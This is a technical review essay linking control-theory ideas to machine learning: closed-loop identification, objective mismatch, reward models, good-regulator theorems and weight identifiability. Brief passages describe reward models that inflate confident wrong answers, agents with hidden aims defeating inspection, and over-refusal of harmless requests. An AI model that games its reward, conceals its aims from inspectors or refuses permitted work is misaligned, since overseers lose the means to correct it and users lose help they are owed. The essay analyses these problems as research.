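*Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) gives an even simpler example. The true system is 1/(s + 1) and the model is 1/s. Under a constant input of 1, the real output settles at 1 while the model's output grows forever, so the model looks very inaccurate. With the feedback u = K·(target − y), the two closed loops become K/(s + 1 + K) and K/(s + K), which are nearly identical when K is large. For a target of 1 and K = 100, the real output settles at 0.99 and the model's at 1. With K = 1, they settle at 0.5 and 1, so the model is good for the controller with K = 100 but bad for the one with K = 1.

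According to Gevers, engineers from 1965 to the late 1980s usually fitted the best model they could and then designed the controller as if that model were correct, an approach called certainty equivalence. This works if the model is exact, but a simplified model always has errors somewhere. Identification for control aims to put the errors where they do little harm.

Let G be the real system, Ĝ the model and C the controller designed from it. The difference between the closed loop the engineer gets and the one the engineer designed is

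GC/(1 + GC) − ĜC/(1 + ĜC) = (G − Ĝ)·C·S·Ŝ,

where S = 1/(1 + GC) and Ŝ = 1/(1 + ĜC). At frequencies where the controller acts strongly, S and Ŝ are small, so even a large model error has little effect. Errors matter most near the *crossover frequency*, where the feedback stops being strong enough to correct them.

When engineers identify a system under feedback, the fitting procedure already weights the model error by the running controller and by S. They can supply the missing factor Ŝ by filtering the data. The fit then targets the errors that matter for control, provided that the controller running during the experiment is the one they are about to design. But they can't design that controller until they have the model. The usual way out is to iterate:

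1. Run the system under the current controller and record its behaviour.
2. Fit a simple model, using a filter based on the previous model and controller.
3. Design a new controller from the model.
4. Install the new controller and repeat.

The textbook *Adaptive Control* contrasts this with ordinary adaptive control, which usually updates the controller at every time step. Waiting for a long record gives better estimates and leaves time for more demanding design methods. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a large application in which the existing controller worked poorly and no adequate physical model was available. The engineers disturbed the plant heavily to get informative data, kept the model's complexity fixed, and stopped after a few rounds.

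Gevers reports that most of the improvement in practice came after the first round. Process engineers adopted the method quickly, partly because they disliked switching off their controllers for an experiment. Gevers cites an estimate that researchers published about 1,500 papers on identification for control between 1991 and 2003.

However, the iterations are not guaranteed to converge or to produce a stable loop. Even when they converge, they generally do not reach the best performance that the chosen class of models and controllers allows. Engineers therefore developed checks for whether a new model or controller was safe to adopt.

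### Choosing the experiment

Even when a model has the right form, the choice of experiment affects which errors remain. Gevers illustrates this with a simulated system that is stable for any feedback gain up to 2.2. An engineer who doesn't know this limit wants the largest gain that would stabilise every model consistent with the data at 95 per cent confidence.

In the first experiment, the engineer applies random inputs without feedback. In the second, the engineer varies the target of a running controller with gain 1. Both experiments produce the same output variance and 1,000 measurements, but the second needs much larger inputs. Over 100 simulated runs, the safe gain averaged 1.36 in the first experiment and 2.04 in the second, where it also varied much less between runs.

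Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, showed more generally that closed-loop data have an advantage for models that contain the true system. The survey by Gevers, Bombois and colleagues, *Optimal Experiment Design for Open and Closed-Loop System Identification*, describes how the field's aim shifted from accurate parameters to models that are useful for a given purpose.

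*Iterative Model Improvement* (Forgione, 2013) compares two ways to pose the experiment design problem. The classical version limits how much the experiment may disturb the plant and looks for the experiment that yields the best controller. The *least costly* version fixes the performance the controller must reach and looks for the experiment that achieves it while disturbing the plant least. The second is closer to how a safety engineer would put the question. Both are difficult to solve because the best experiment depends on the system the engineer is trying to learn about.

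### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Researchers usually train the model to maximise *likelihood*, the probability it assigns to the next states that occurred. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a higher likelihood leads to more reward.

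"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making the two-legged Half-Cheetah run. It compared 1,000 trained models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, measuring the likelihood each model assigned to three kinds of data: expert runs, runs from the learning program itself, and samples from the whole range of states and actions. Models that assigned higher likelihood to the expert data tended to earn more reward, though with a lot of scatter. For data covering the whole range, there was no clear trend.

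On the cart task, the reward also peaked at a very different point in training from the one where prediction error on held-out data was lowest. Stopping training at the lowest error would therefore not produce the best controller.

In another experiment, the researchers searched for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They started from a cart model with a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that likelihood can't guarantee good control. It doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models, since the researchers were looking for one.

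The proposed remedy gives more weight to data near an expert's trajectory, so more of the model's capacity goes to states that matter for the task. The weight is proportional to e^(−d), where d is a data point's distance from the trajectory. This helped the program learn the cart task from small datasets, but results varied more with large ones. Training only on points very close to the trajectory made performance worse, because the planner is partly random and strays from the path. The method also requires knowing a good trajectory in advance, which reduces the need to learn one.

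A state's distance from the expert's path is only a rough guide to its importance, because a nearby state can hardly affect the outcome while the robot can fall over in one further away. The formula from identification for control instead weights model errors by their effect on the closed loop.

### Four families of remedies

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers and sorted the remedies into four families:

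- *Distribution correction* reweights the data, for example towards situations that the current policy is likely to meet.
- *Control as inference* treats good behaviour as something to infer, and derives the training of both model and policy from one probabilistic objective.
- *Value equivalence* asks only that the model predict the value of future states correctly. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, uses a model of this kind.
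- *Differentiable planning* computes how a change to the model would change the resulting plan, and adjusts the model to improve the decisions directly.

A model fitted to one purpose may not suit another. Model B of the reactor yields the optimal controller when control effort is not penalised, but with q = r = 1 it yields a gain of about 1.08 instead of 0.79, which makes the average cost 13 per cent higher than necessary.

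Wei and colleagues raise the same concern about transferring models between tasks. They also point out a problem for people who inspect a model to understand what a program will do. If the model was deliberately trained to depart from reality, a false prediction may not be a fault, and correcting it could make the decisions worse.

### A deliberately optimistic model

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on a single objective. In simplified form, the policy collects a modified reward while acting in the learned model:

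log(reward) + log(p/q),

where p is the real probability of the next state and q the model's. The second term penalises transitions that the model considers much more likely than they are. Since p is unknown, a classifier estimates the ratio by learning to tell real transitions from simulated ones. With the right discounting, the total is never more than the logarithm of the true expected return, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum.

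The best model under this objective is more optimistic than the true one. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 1 or 3 with equal probability. The true average is 2, with logarithm 0.69. A truthful model gives an objective of 0.55, but a model that assigns 25 per cent to the reward of 1 and 75 per cent to the reward of 3 gives 0.69, which equals the logarithm of the true average, so the bound is exact. With the ordinary reward, the optimistic model would predict an average of 2.5, an overestimate that the penalty prevents.

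In a simulated grid, the program found its goal faster with the optimistic model than with an accurate one. The practical version for robots matched a strong standard method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would move towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it. This is physically wrong but may have made the task easier to learn.

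The guarantee does not hold for that practical version. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the penalty discouraged exploration on the robot tasks, so they removed it from the policy's reward but kept the optimistic way of training the model. Without the penalty, the theory no longer rules out a policy that exploits the model's optimism.

### Did control engineers get there first?

Lambert and colleagues cite one paper from identification for control, the 1996 paper by Hjalmarsson and colleagues, for the benefits of closed-loop data rather than for the idea that a model should suit its controller. They describe system identification as an attempt to build one accurate model for any task, and trace objective mismatch to assumptions inherited from it. This fairly describes the older practice, but Gevers and others had argued against it for 15 years.

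The later papers, by Wei and colleagues and by Eysenbach and colleagues, cite no work from identification for control. For their review, Wei and colleagues searched for the phrase "objective mismatch" and followed citations to and from the 2020 paper, so they were unlikely to find a literature that used another name for the problem.

| Newer remedy | Closest idea in identification for control | How close the match is |
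|---|---|---|
| Distribution correction | Identifying again under the latest controller | Close |
| Value equivalence | Judging a model by the closed loop it produces | Same principle, different measure |
| Differentiable planning | Choosing the model for the performance it achieves | Same goal, but with a new way to compute it |
| Control as inference | None | The optimistic model is new here |

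The general principle is a rediscovery by the strict definition, but most of the individual algorithms are not, because the older methods dealt mainly with linear systems and did not explain how to train a neural network. Gevers had stated the goal of choosing a model for the performance it achieves, but considered the problem impossible to solve in its general form.

Lambert and colleagues suggest, as future work, alternating between improving the trajectory and reweighting the data around it. They do not mention that control engineers had studied alternating schemes of this kind and found that they can settle on a poor controller or fail to converge. The new version may not have these problems, but they are the first things to test for.

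### Reward models

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra, who had both worked on the 2020 paper, argued that objective mismatch arises here too. Developers train the reward model to predict comparisons, train the language model to earn reward, and judge the result by other tests. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Lambert and Calandra linked the mismatch to problems such as models refusing harmless requests.

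The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of language models trained with it. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce language models that performed quite differently.

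Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved one reason for this. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. A language model currently writes A and B almost equally often and C once in a thousand times. Two reward models score the answers as follows:

| | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
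| Second reward model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 |

In the standard softmax model, the push towards A is π(A)·(r(A) − average reward), where π(A) is the probability of writing A and r(A) is its score. This is about 0.003 for the first reward model and 0.25 for the second, so the language model learns to prefer A about 80 times as fast with the less accurate reward model. Learning is slower with the first because it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the language model tends to write. Dividing the scores by their spread among those answers, as some training methods do, would reduce the second reward model's advantage to about fivefold.

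The result depends on the language model. If it wrote B and C about equally often and A almost never, the second reward model would at first push it towards C, the worst answer. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for training another, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. The ranking of the two reactor models likewise reversed when the controller changed.

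A reward model's accuracy is a better guide to its usefulness when the reward model has less influence on what the language model writes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark was a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. Accuracy was a less reliable guide to the results of reinforcement learning, which also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same base model. Unlike picking among finished answers, reinforcement learning changes the language model, moving it towards answers that the comparisons may not have covered.

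This suggests the same remedy as in identification for control, which is to collect new comparisons on the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model. The analogy is weaker when developers need to check whether the new version is better. The reactor's operator knows the cost function and can read the temperature, so the operator soon sees the bad results of a bad model. A reward model is itself an estimate of the objective, so an error in it has the same effect as a thermometer that reads low. If it scores confident but wrong answers too highly, training will produce more of them and the measured reward will rise. Another round of comparisons will repeat the mistake if confidence also impresses the raters.

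## Whether a capable agent must contain a model of its world

Model B of the reactor predicted badly but led to the best possible controller, which raises the question of whether a good controller needs a model at all. Several theorems since 1970 seem to show that it does, but "model" means very different things in them, and some prove much less than their papers' titles suggest. The theorems interest AI safety researchers because a model inside a capable agent would give people something to inspect.

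### Every good regulator

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that a regulator's designer must build a model. In their setup, the system is in a state S, the regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation is successful if the entropy of Z is as small as possible, meaning outcomes vary as little as possible.

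Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a regulator that, in one state, sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes an action that leads to outcome 2. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall makes the outcomes less varied, so an optimal regulator never mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state. If it mixes actions with the same outcome, it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so its action R is a function of the state S. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

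A function can be trivial, however. Let S be the flow of water arriving at a valve, let R be 0 (shut) or 1 (open), and let the outcome be R·S. Keeping the valve shut makes the outcome zero every time, so its entropy is as low as possible. By the 1970 definition, the shut valve is a model of any river that feeds it. Keeping it shut also counts as successful regulation, even if people needed the water, because entropy measures only how much the outcome varies.

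The proof also gives the regulator direct access to S, so the regulator does not need to infer it. The word "every" in the title is too strong. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but considered those unnecessarily complex.

A commenter on the post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything. Conant and Ashby had considered regulators that respond only to errors, but called them "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because such regulators can act only after an error has occurred. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain reacts once the cow's blood has cooled, while nerves in its skin sense the cold wind and react earlier. Control theorists soon proved a more precise theorem about regulators that use error feedback.

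### What an integrator reproduces

Let x be the deviation of a room's temperature from its target, u the heating or cooling, and d a constant disturbance, such as the warmth from a machine:

dx/dt = −x + u + d, with d = 1.

Under proportional feedback, u = −9x, this becomes dx/dt = −10x + 1, and the deviation settles at 0.1. A gain of 99 would reduce it to 0.01, but no gain can remove it, because this controller cools only when there is a deviation.

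Now add an integrator, a variable z that accumulates the error:

dz/dt = x, with u = −9x − 25z.

The loop can come to rest only when dz/dt = 0, which means x = 0. At that point 25z = 1, so the controller cancels the disturbance exactly. It can do this because an integrator with zero input obeys the same equation as the disturbance, "rate of change = 0", and so holds its value.

A fixed correction, u = −9x − 1, would also remove the error, but only if the equipment works exactly as assumed. If it delivers 90 per cent of the intended cooling, an error of about 0.011 remains. With the integrator, z rises until the cooling is sufficient, and the error returns to zero.

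The integrator cannot cancel every disturbance. If d is a sine wave of amplitude 1 at 2 radians per second, the temperature keeps oscillating with an amplitude of about 0.07. To remove this oscillation, the controller must contain an oscillator of the same frequency.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the general result, the *internal model principle*, in 1976. It covers linear systems with a finite number of state variables and constant parameters. For regulation to stay perfect when some of those parameters change slightly, the controller must use feedback of the regulated variable, and the feedback path must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and targets. Wonham (2018) asserts a version for a very general class of systems, but according to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), no complete nonlinear version with equally strong guarantees is generally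 available.

The internal model describes the disturbance, not the plant. The integrator represents the disturbance as constant but contains nothing about how quickly the room loses heat, and the same integrator could serve in a furnace or a ship. The internal model is also required only for perfect control. The controller with a gain of 99 has no integrator and is accurate enough for most purposes.

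### The principle as Bayesian reasoning

Cognitive scientists often describe the brain as having an internal model in a different sense, a set of beliefs that it updates by Bayes' rule. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, connected the two senses. They worked with an abstract version of the principle that doesn't require linearity, and identified four assumptions behind it:

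1. An environment that nothing else influences acts on a plant, and a controller observes the plant's full state.
2. From any starting point, the system eventually reaches its target and stays there.
3. Once the system is on target, the controller runs as if it had no input.
4. Once the system has settled, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

The settled room satisfies the last two assumptions. At x = 0, the integrator receives no input, and each value of d corresponds to exactly one value of z. From the first three assumptions, Baltieri and colleagues derive that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. "Model" here means a simplified version whose states change in step with those of the original. They need the fourth assumption to conclude that the controller models the environment alone, which is how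 the principle is usually stated.

They find the fourth assumption hard to justify in practice and call the third quite strong. The third fails if the room has random draughts and the target is a range of temperatures, because the controller must keep reacting to stay within the range.

When such a model exists, an observer can also interpret the controller's state as a belief about the world. In the room, z = 0.04 would be the belief that d = 1. Each belief is a set of possible states, without probabilities. These beliefs are also a very simple case of Bayesian reasoning, because once the error is zero it stays zero, and new observations never change the beliefs in a way the controller could not have predicted.

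### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the title and summary of the 1970 paper perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematical paper. He then repaired the theorem in stages. In the first, the regulator sees only some data X about the system and maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two sets of data give the same probabilities for the system's state S, the regulator faces the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator acts the same way in both cases. Its actions therefore depend on the data only through the *posterior*, the distribution of S given X.

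Such a regulator behaves as if it calculated the posterior, but it may not do so. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this result to regulators that minimise entropy and stresses that theorems of this kind concern behaviour rather than internal structure.

In the second stage, the regulator receives data X, must store a memory M, and later receives information Y that determines which decision it faces. Suppose X is a morning's barometer readings and S is whether it will rain. In the afternoon, someone offers a bet on rain. If the bet is always at even odds, the regulator needs to remember only whether rain is more likely than not. If the bet could be at any odds, the regulator must remember the probability of rain, because forecasts of 60 and 70 per cent call for different decisions when a bet is worth taking only above 65 per cent.

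Wentworth proved that the regulator's memory M must be equivalent to the posterior under four conditions. The regulator must decide optimally, information must arrive in more than one round, M must contain as little information as possible, and the possible decisions must be varied enough to tell any two posteriors apart. This is a more meaningful sense of "model" than the one used in 1970. But a trained neural network is rarely exactly optimal, and it need not store the least information possible.

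### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced exact optimality with a minimum level of competence at many goals. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state. For a given history and goal, it always chooses the same action.
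- Goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem is that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with

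|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives a procedure for computing the estimate. Suppose pressing a button in state s leads to state s′ with probability 0.3. The agent's behaviour reflects this probability, but the investigator does not know it.

1. The investigator picks a number of attempts, say 50, and a threshold k.
2. The agent's goal is an either-or choice. Either it presses the button first and then reaches s′ *at most* k times in 50 attempts, or it pulls a lever first and then reaches s′ *more than* k times.
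3. The agent's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.
4. The investigator raises k until the agent switches from the lever to the button.
5. The estimate is (k − ½)/50.

An optimal agent switches at k = 15, because 15 is the median number of successes, and the estimate is 0.29. An agent with δ = 0.5, which may succeed only half as often as an optimal agent, can switch at 14, 15 or 16, which gives an estimate between 0.27 and 0.31. The general formula guarantees only that the error is below about 0.09 here, since each attempt uses two sub-goals and n is 101.

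In system identification terms, this is a result about identifiability, with the goals as test signals. A reactor's parameters can't be identified from data recorded under one fixed gain, and the behavior of an agent with one fixed goal may reveal equally little about its world. Richens and colleagues make a similar comparison with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from the policy and the environment, whereas they infer the environment from the policy and the goals.

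They also proved that the goals must extend beyond the next step. An agent's policy can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. If all actions have the same effects, for example, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

The experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As training data increased from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities at a goal depth of 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034. The procedure worked fairly well even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Each agent had explicitly learned a transition model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from behaviour alone. It does not test whether agents trained without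 an explicit model acquire one.

### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple machines that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reconcile these machines with Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They do so by redefining "model". They call an agent a good regulator if some non-empty set of joint states of agent and environment contains only acceptable states and the pair never leaves that set once inside.

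A thermostat shows how an observer can attribute beliefs to a simple controller. The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 22 degrees and on at 18. If the room starts within that range, its temperature stays between 18 and 21 while the heater is on and between 19 and 22 while it is off. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs about the temperature, and the switching as an update to those beliefs in response to its sensor.

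Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret every good regulator, in their sense, as having beliefs about its environment. Their proof doesn't assume that the agent sees the full state of what it regulates, unlike the paper by Baltieri and colleagues, which has the same four authors. Because the result is so general, the model may be trivial. For example, a machine with only one internal state has only one belief, which never changes. The beliefs also depend on what the observer counts as acceptable, so they are not a property of the machine alone.

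### Shared information

Ruffini defines a model in terms of description length. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A regulator R is good for a world W if it makes the world's output easier to describe, and Δ is the number of bits by which K falls. The two share information M if describing them together takes M fewer bits than describing them separately. If shorter programs are more probable in advance, the probability of any particular pair, given the output, is at most

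C·2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this limit. Ruffini concludes that a successful regulator with little information about its world is exponentially unlikely.

This conclusion does not follow, because the limit applies to each pair separately and there may be a great many pairs. Suppose a machine prints a fixed random string of 1,000 bits, but prints zeros if someone holds down a switch. A regulator that holds down the switch makes the output about 1,000 bits simpler and shares almost no information with the machine. Under the theorem, this pair has a probability of at most about C·2^(−1000). But there are 2^1000 such machines, one for each string, so the pairs together need not be improbable. As with the shut valve, a regulator can sometimes remove variety without having information about its source.

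### Old and new theorems compared

| Theorem | What counts as a model | Can it be trivial? |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The action is a function of the system's state | Yes |
| Francis and Wonham | A part of the controller reproduces the dynamics of disturbances and targets | Only as simple as those signals |
| Wentworth, second stage | The memory is equivalent to the posterior | Only if the data are uninformative |
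| Baltieri and colleagues | The controller's states change in step with those of the world | Yes |
| Richens and colleagues | The policy determines the transition probabilities | Not for goals with many steps |
| Virgo and colleagues | An observer can assign consistent beliefs | Yes |
| Ruffini | The regulator and the world share information | Not by definition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a model |

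Wentworth's theorem repairs Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem by keeping its aim and supplying the missing conditions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is better described as a replacement, since its proof shares only the general idea with the original. They criticise Conant and Ashby for treating a deterministic policy as a model even when it is constant, and cite Wentworth's post for further discussion. Baltieri and colleagues reinterpret the 1976 internal model principle, and Virgo and colleagues prove a new theorem with a different notion of model.

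Of the two works with the clearest links to AI safety, Wentworth's post does not mention Francis and Wonham's 1976 result, and Richens and colleagues do not cite it, though they cite a control textbook for the idea of a goal state. By the strict definition, neither work is a rediscovery, because the internal model principle does not imply either theorem. The principle concerns the dynamics of external signals, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the effects of the agent's own actions.

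Other recent authors do discuss the internal model principle. Baltieri and colleagues analyse its assumptions in detail, Ruffini contrasts it with the 1970 theorem, and Virgo and colleagues cite both. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) also cites the 1976 paper, but describes its internal model as an observer that simulates the regulator, which is not what Francis and Wonham proved. In AI safety, *The Internal Model Principle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains Wonham's abstract version and discusses whether it could help show that agents must have a certain structure.

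The 1976 paper gave control engineers a theorem with explicit conditions and a clear answer to what the model is a model of. Researchers who miss it and start from the 1970 paper have to work this out again.

### Inspecting and predicting AI agents

The result of Richens and colleagues is the most encouraging for people who inspect AI agents. If an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its policy must contain information about how its world works, whatever its architecture and training. The network's internal activity produces the policy, so that activity must contain the information too, although the theorem doesn't locate it or show that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models from agents and use them to check the safety of plans in environments that people don't understand well.

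Extraction is far from practical. Even the 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each needs its own series of questions. An agent that browses the web or runs a company's software has no short list of states and sees only part of its surroundings, so the theorem does not cover it.

The procedure also assumes that the agent pursues the goals it receives. If its choices reflect another aim, the recovered probabilities could be wrong without any sign of a problem. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for agents with mistaken beliefs. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even where it is false. This could help explain an agent's errors, but the variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it.

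Even an accurate model of the world is not enough to predict what an agent will do, because that also depends on the agent's goal. The same behaviour can fit several goals, and the usual methods for inferring a goal from behaviour require knowledge of the environment. An investigator who knows neither the goal nor the environment therefore can't simply infer one and then the other.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events, which matter a great deal for safety. Suppose an action causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts. In 50 attempts, the most likely number of accidents is zero, as it would be if the rate were one in 100. An optimal agent makes the same choices in both cases at this goal depth, so its competence is no evidence that it has learned the difference.

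The recovered model may also fail when conditions change. If two quantities always change together, an agent can learn to predict both and be optimal at every goal in that environment without learning which one causes the other. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. That requirement is closer to the internal model principle, in which robustness to change rules out the fixed correction and makes the integrator necessary.

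## What behaviour reveals about a network's internal structure

Richens and colleagues showed that a capable agent's network must contain information about its world, but not where that information is or how the network uses it. Since the 1960s, control theorists have studied the related question of how much two systems can differ internally if they respond identically to every input. Linear systems can differ greatly, while many neural networks can hardly differ.

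### One system in two sets of coordinates

Suppose two tanks start empty, and at each step an operator pours u litres into each. The first tank keeps 90 per cent of its contents from one step to the next, and the second keeps 50 per cent. A gauge shows the total:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9·x₁(t) + u(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₂(t) + u(t), y = x₁ + x₂.

If the operator pours one litre into each tank and then stops, the gauge reads 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.85.

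In a second installation, all 2u litres go into the first tank. At each step, each tank keeps 70 per cent of its contents, passes 20 per cent to the other tank and loses 10 per cent. The gauge shows only the first tank:

z₁(t+1) = 0.7·z₁(t) + 0.2·z₂(t) + 2·u(t), z₂(t+1) = 0.2·z₁(t) + 0.7·z₂(t), y = z₁.

The gauge again reads 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.85. The two installations also give the same readings for every other input, because the second set of equations is the first rewritten in the coordinates z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. But the two sets describe conflicting mechanisms, since the tanks are separate in one and connected in the other.

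*Realization theory*, which grew out of Kalman's work, studies which internal systems can produce a given behaviour. Bensoussan, Gelir and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems and Machine Learning*, review its main result for systems of the form x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t), where u is the input, x the internal state and y the output. If the state starts at zero, the system's input-output behaviour depends only on the products CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. Replacing A, B and C with T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT, for any invertible matrix T, leaves these products, and so the behaviour, unchanged, because each T cancels with a T⁻¹.

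Kalman proved that nothing else can vary if both systems are *minimal*, meaning they use as few state variables as possible. A system is minimal exactly when it is controllable and *observable*, meaning its outputs eventually reveal its state. A third tank with no pipes and no gauge would make the system non-minimal, and no experiment on the inputs and outputs could detect that tank.

Behaviour determines the number of states in a minimal system and the two decay factors, 0.9 and 0.5. Of the eight numbers in A, B and C, the choice of T accounts for four and behaviour determines the other four.

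### Why three tanh units leave 48 possibilities

A unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an *activation function*. Many early networks used tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The neural network researcher Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether a network's behaviour determines its weights, apart from some obvious symmetries. Héctor Sussmann, a control theorist, proved in 1992 that it does for networks with one layer of hidden tanh units. Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, extended the result to recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another.

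How much a network's behaviour reveals about its weights depends on its activation function σ, as a single unit with output c·σ(b·u) shows. If σ is linear, behaviour reveals only the product c·b, so 3·(2u) and 2·(3u) are the same function. With tanh, 3·tanh(2u) and 2·tanh(3u) still have the same slope at zero, but the first levels off at 3 and the second at 2. For any nonzero b and c, the first and third derivatives of c·tanh(b·u) at zero reveal c·b and c·b³. Dividing the second by the first gives b², but the sign of b can't be determined, because −3·tanh(−2u) equals 3·tanh(2u).

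With more units, a change of coordinates T preserves the behaviour if σ(Tx) = Tσ(x). Every invertible T satisfies this when σ is linear, but when σ is tanh, T can only reorder the units and flip their signs. The coordinates used for the tanks would fail, because tanh(x₁ + x₂) is not tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂). Three units have 3! = 6 orders and 2³ = 8 choices of sign, so there are 48 equivalent networks. All 48 do the same computation with the units relabelled, so the choice among them doesn't matter for studying the mechanism.

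Albertini and Sontag state the theorem's conditions for discrete-time networks in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*. Each hidden unit must receive some input directly and affect some output directly, no two units may have equal or opposite input weights, and a related linear system must be controllable. Weights drawn at random meet these conditions with probability 1. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel proved a similar theorem for tanh networks with many layers, under stricter conditions on the weights.

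These theorems assume exact knowledge of the output for every input, which nobody has. Take two networks that both satisfy the conditions:

2·tanh(u) + tanh(1.01·u) and tanh(u) + 2·tanh(1.01·u).

The two networks' output weights differ by a factor of two, but their outputs never differ by more than 0.005. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 2,000 measurements at the most informative input.

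An exciting input for a tanh network has to be large as well as varied. Small inputs keep the units in the range where tanh is almost linear, so most of the linear system's ambiguity returns in practice. For example, 3·tanh(2u) and 2·tanh(3u) give 0.299 and 0.298 at u = 0.05, but 2.89 and 1.99 at u = 1.

### ReLU networks

Many later networks use ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) therefore treats networks as equivalent if they differ only in the order of their hidden units and in positive rescaling like this. A ReLU network thus has infinitely many equivalent versions, compared with 48 for a tanh network with one layer of three hidden units, but the differences between them are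 still trivial.

Deep ReLU networks can have other redundancies. Suppose a second-layer unit computes ReLU(−h − 1), where h is the output of an earlier ReLU unit. Because h is never negative, the second unit is always off. The network's output stays the same under small changes to that unit's incoming weight and bias, and under any change to its outgoing weight. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) measures redundancy by counting the independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function, and shows that this count depends on the weights. According to *Flat oceans* (2026), complete descriptions of equivalence exist for tanh-type networks and shallow ReLU networks, but the deep ReLU case is only partly settled.

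Researchers have also turned identifiability into a practical method. For example, the output of the unit 3·ReLU(2u − 1) is flat up to u = 0.5 and then rises with slope 6. The position of the bend gives the ratio of bias to weight, and the change in slope gives the product 3 × 2. The unit 6·ReLU(u − 0.5) computes the same function, so outputs alone can't distinguish the two. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording use such bends in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019). They prove that the boundaries where a deep network bends can reveal its architecture, weights and biases, and in many cases they can find those boundaries just by querying the network. A company that wants to keep its weights secret can defeat the method simply by adding noise to the outputs.

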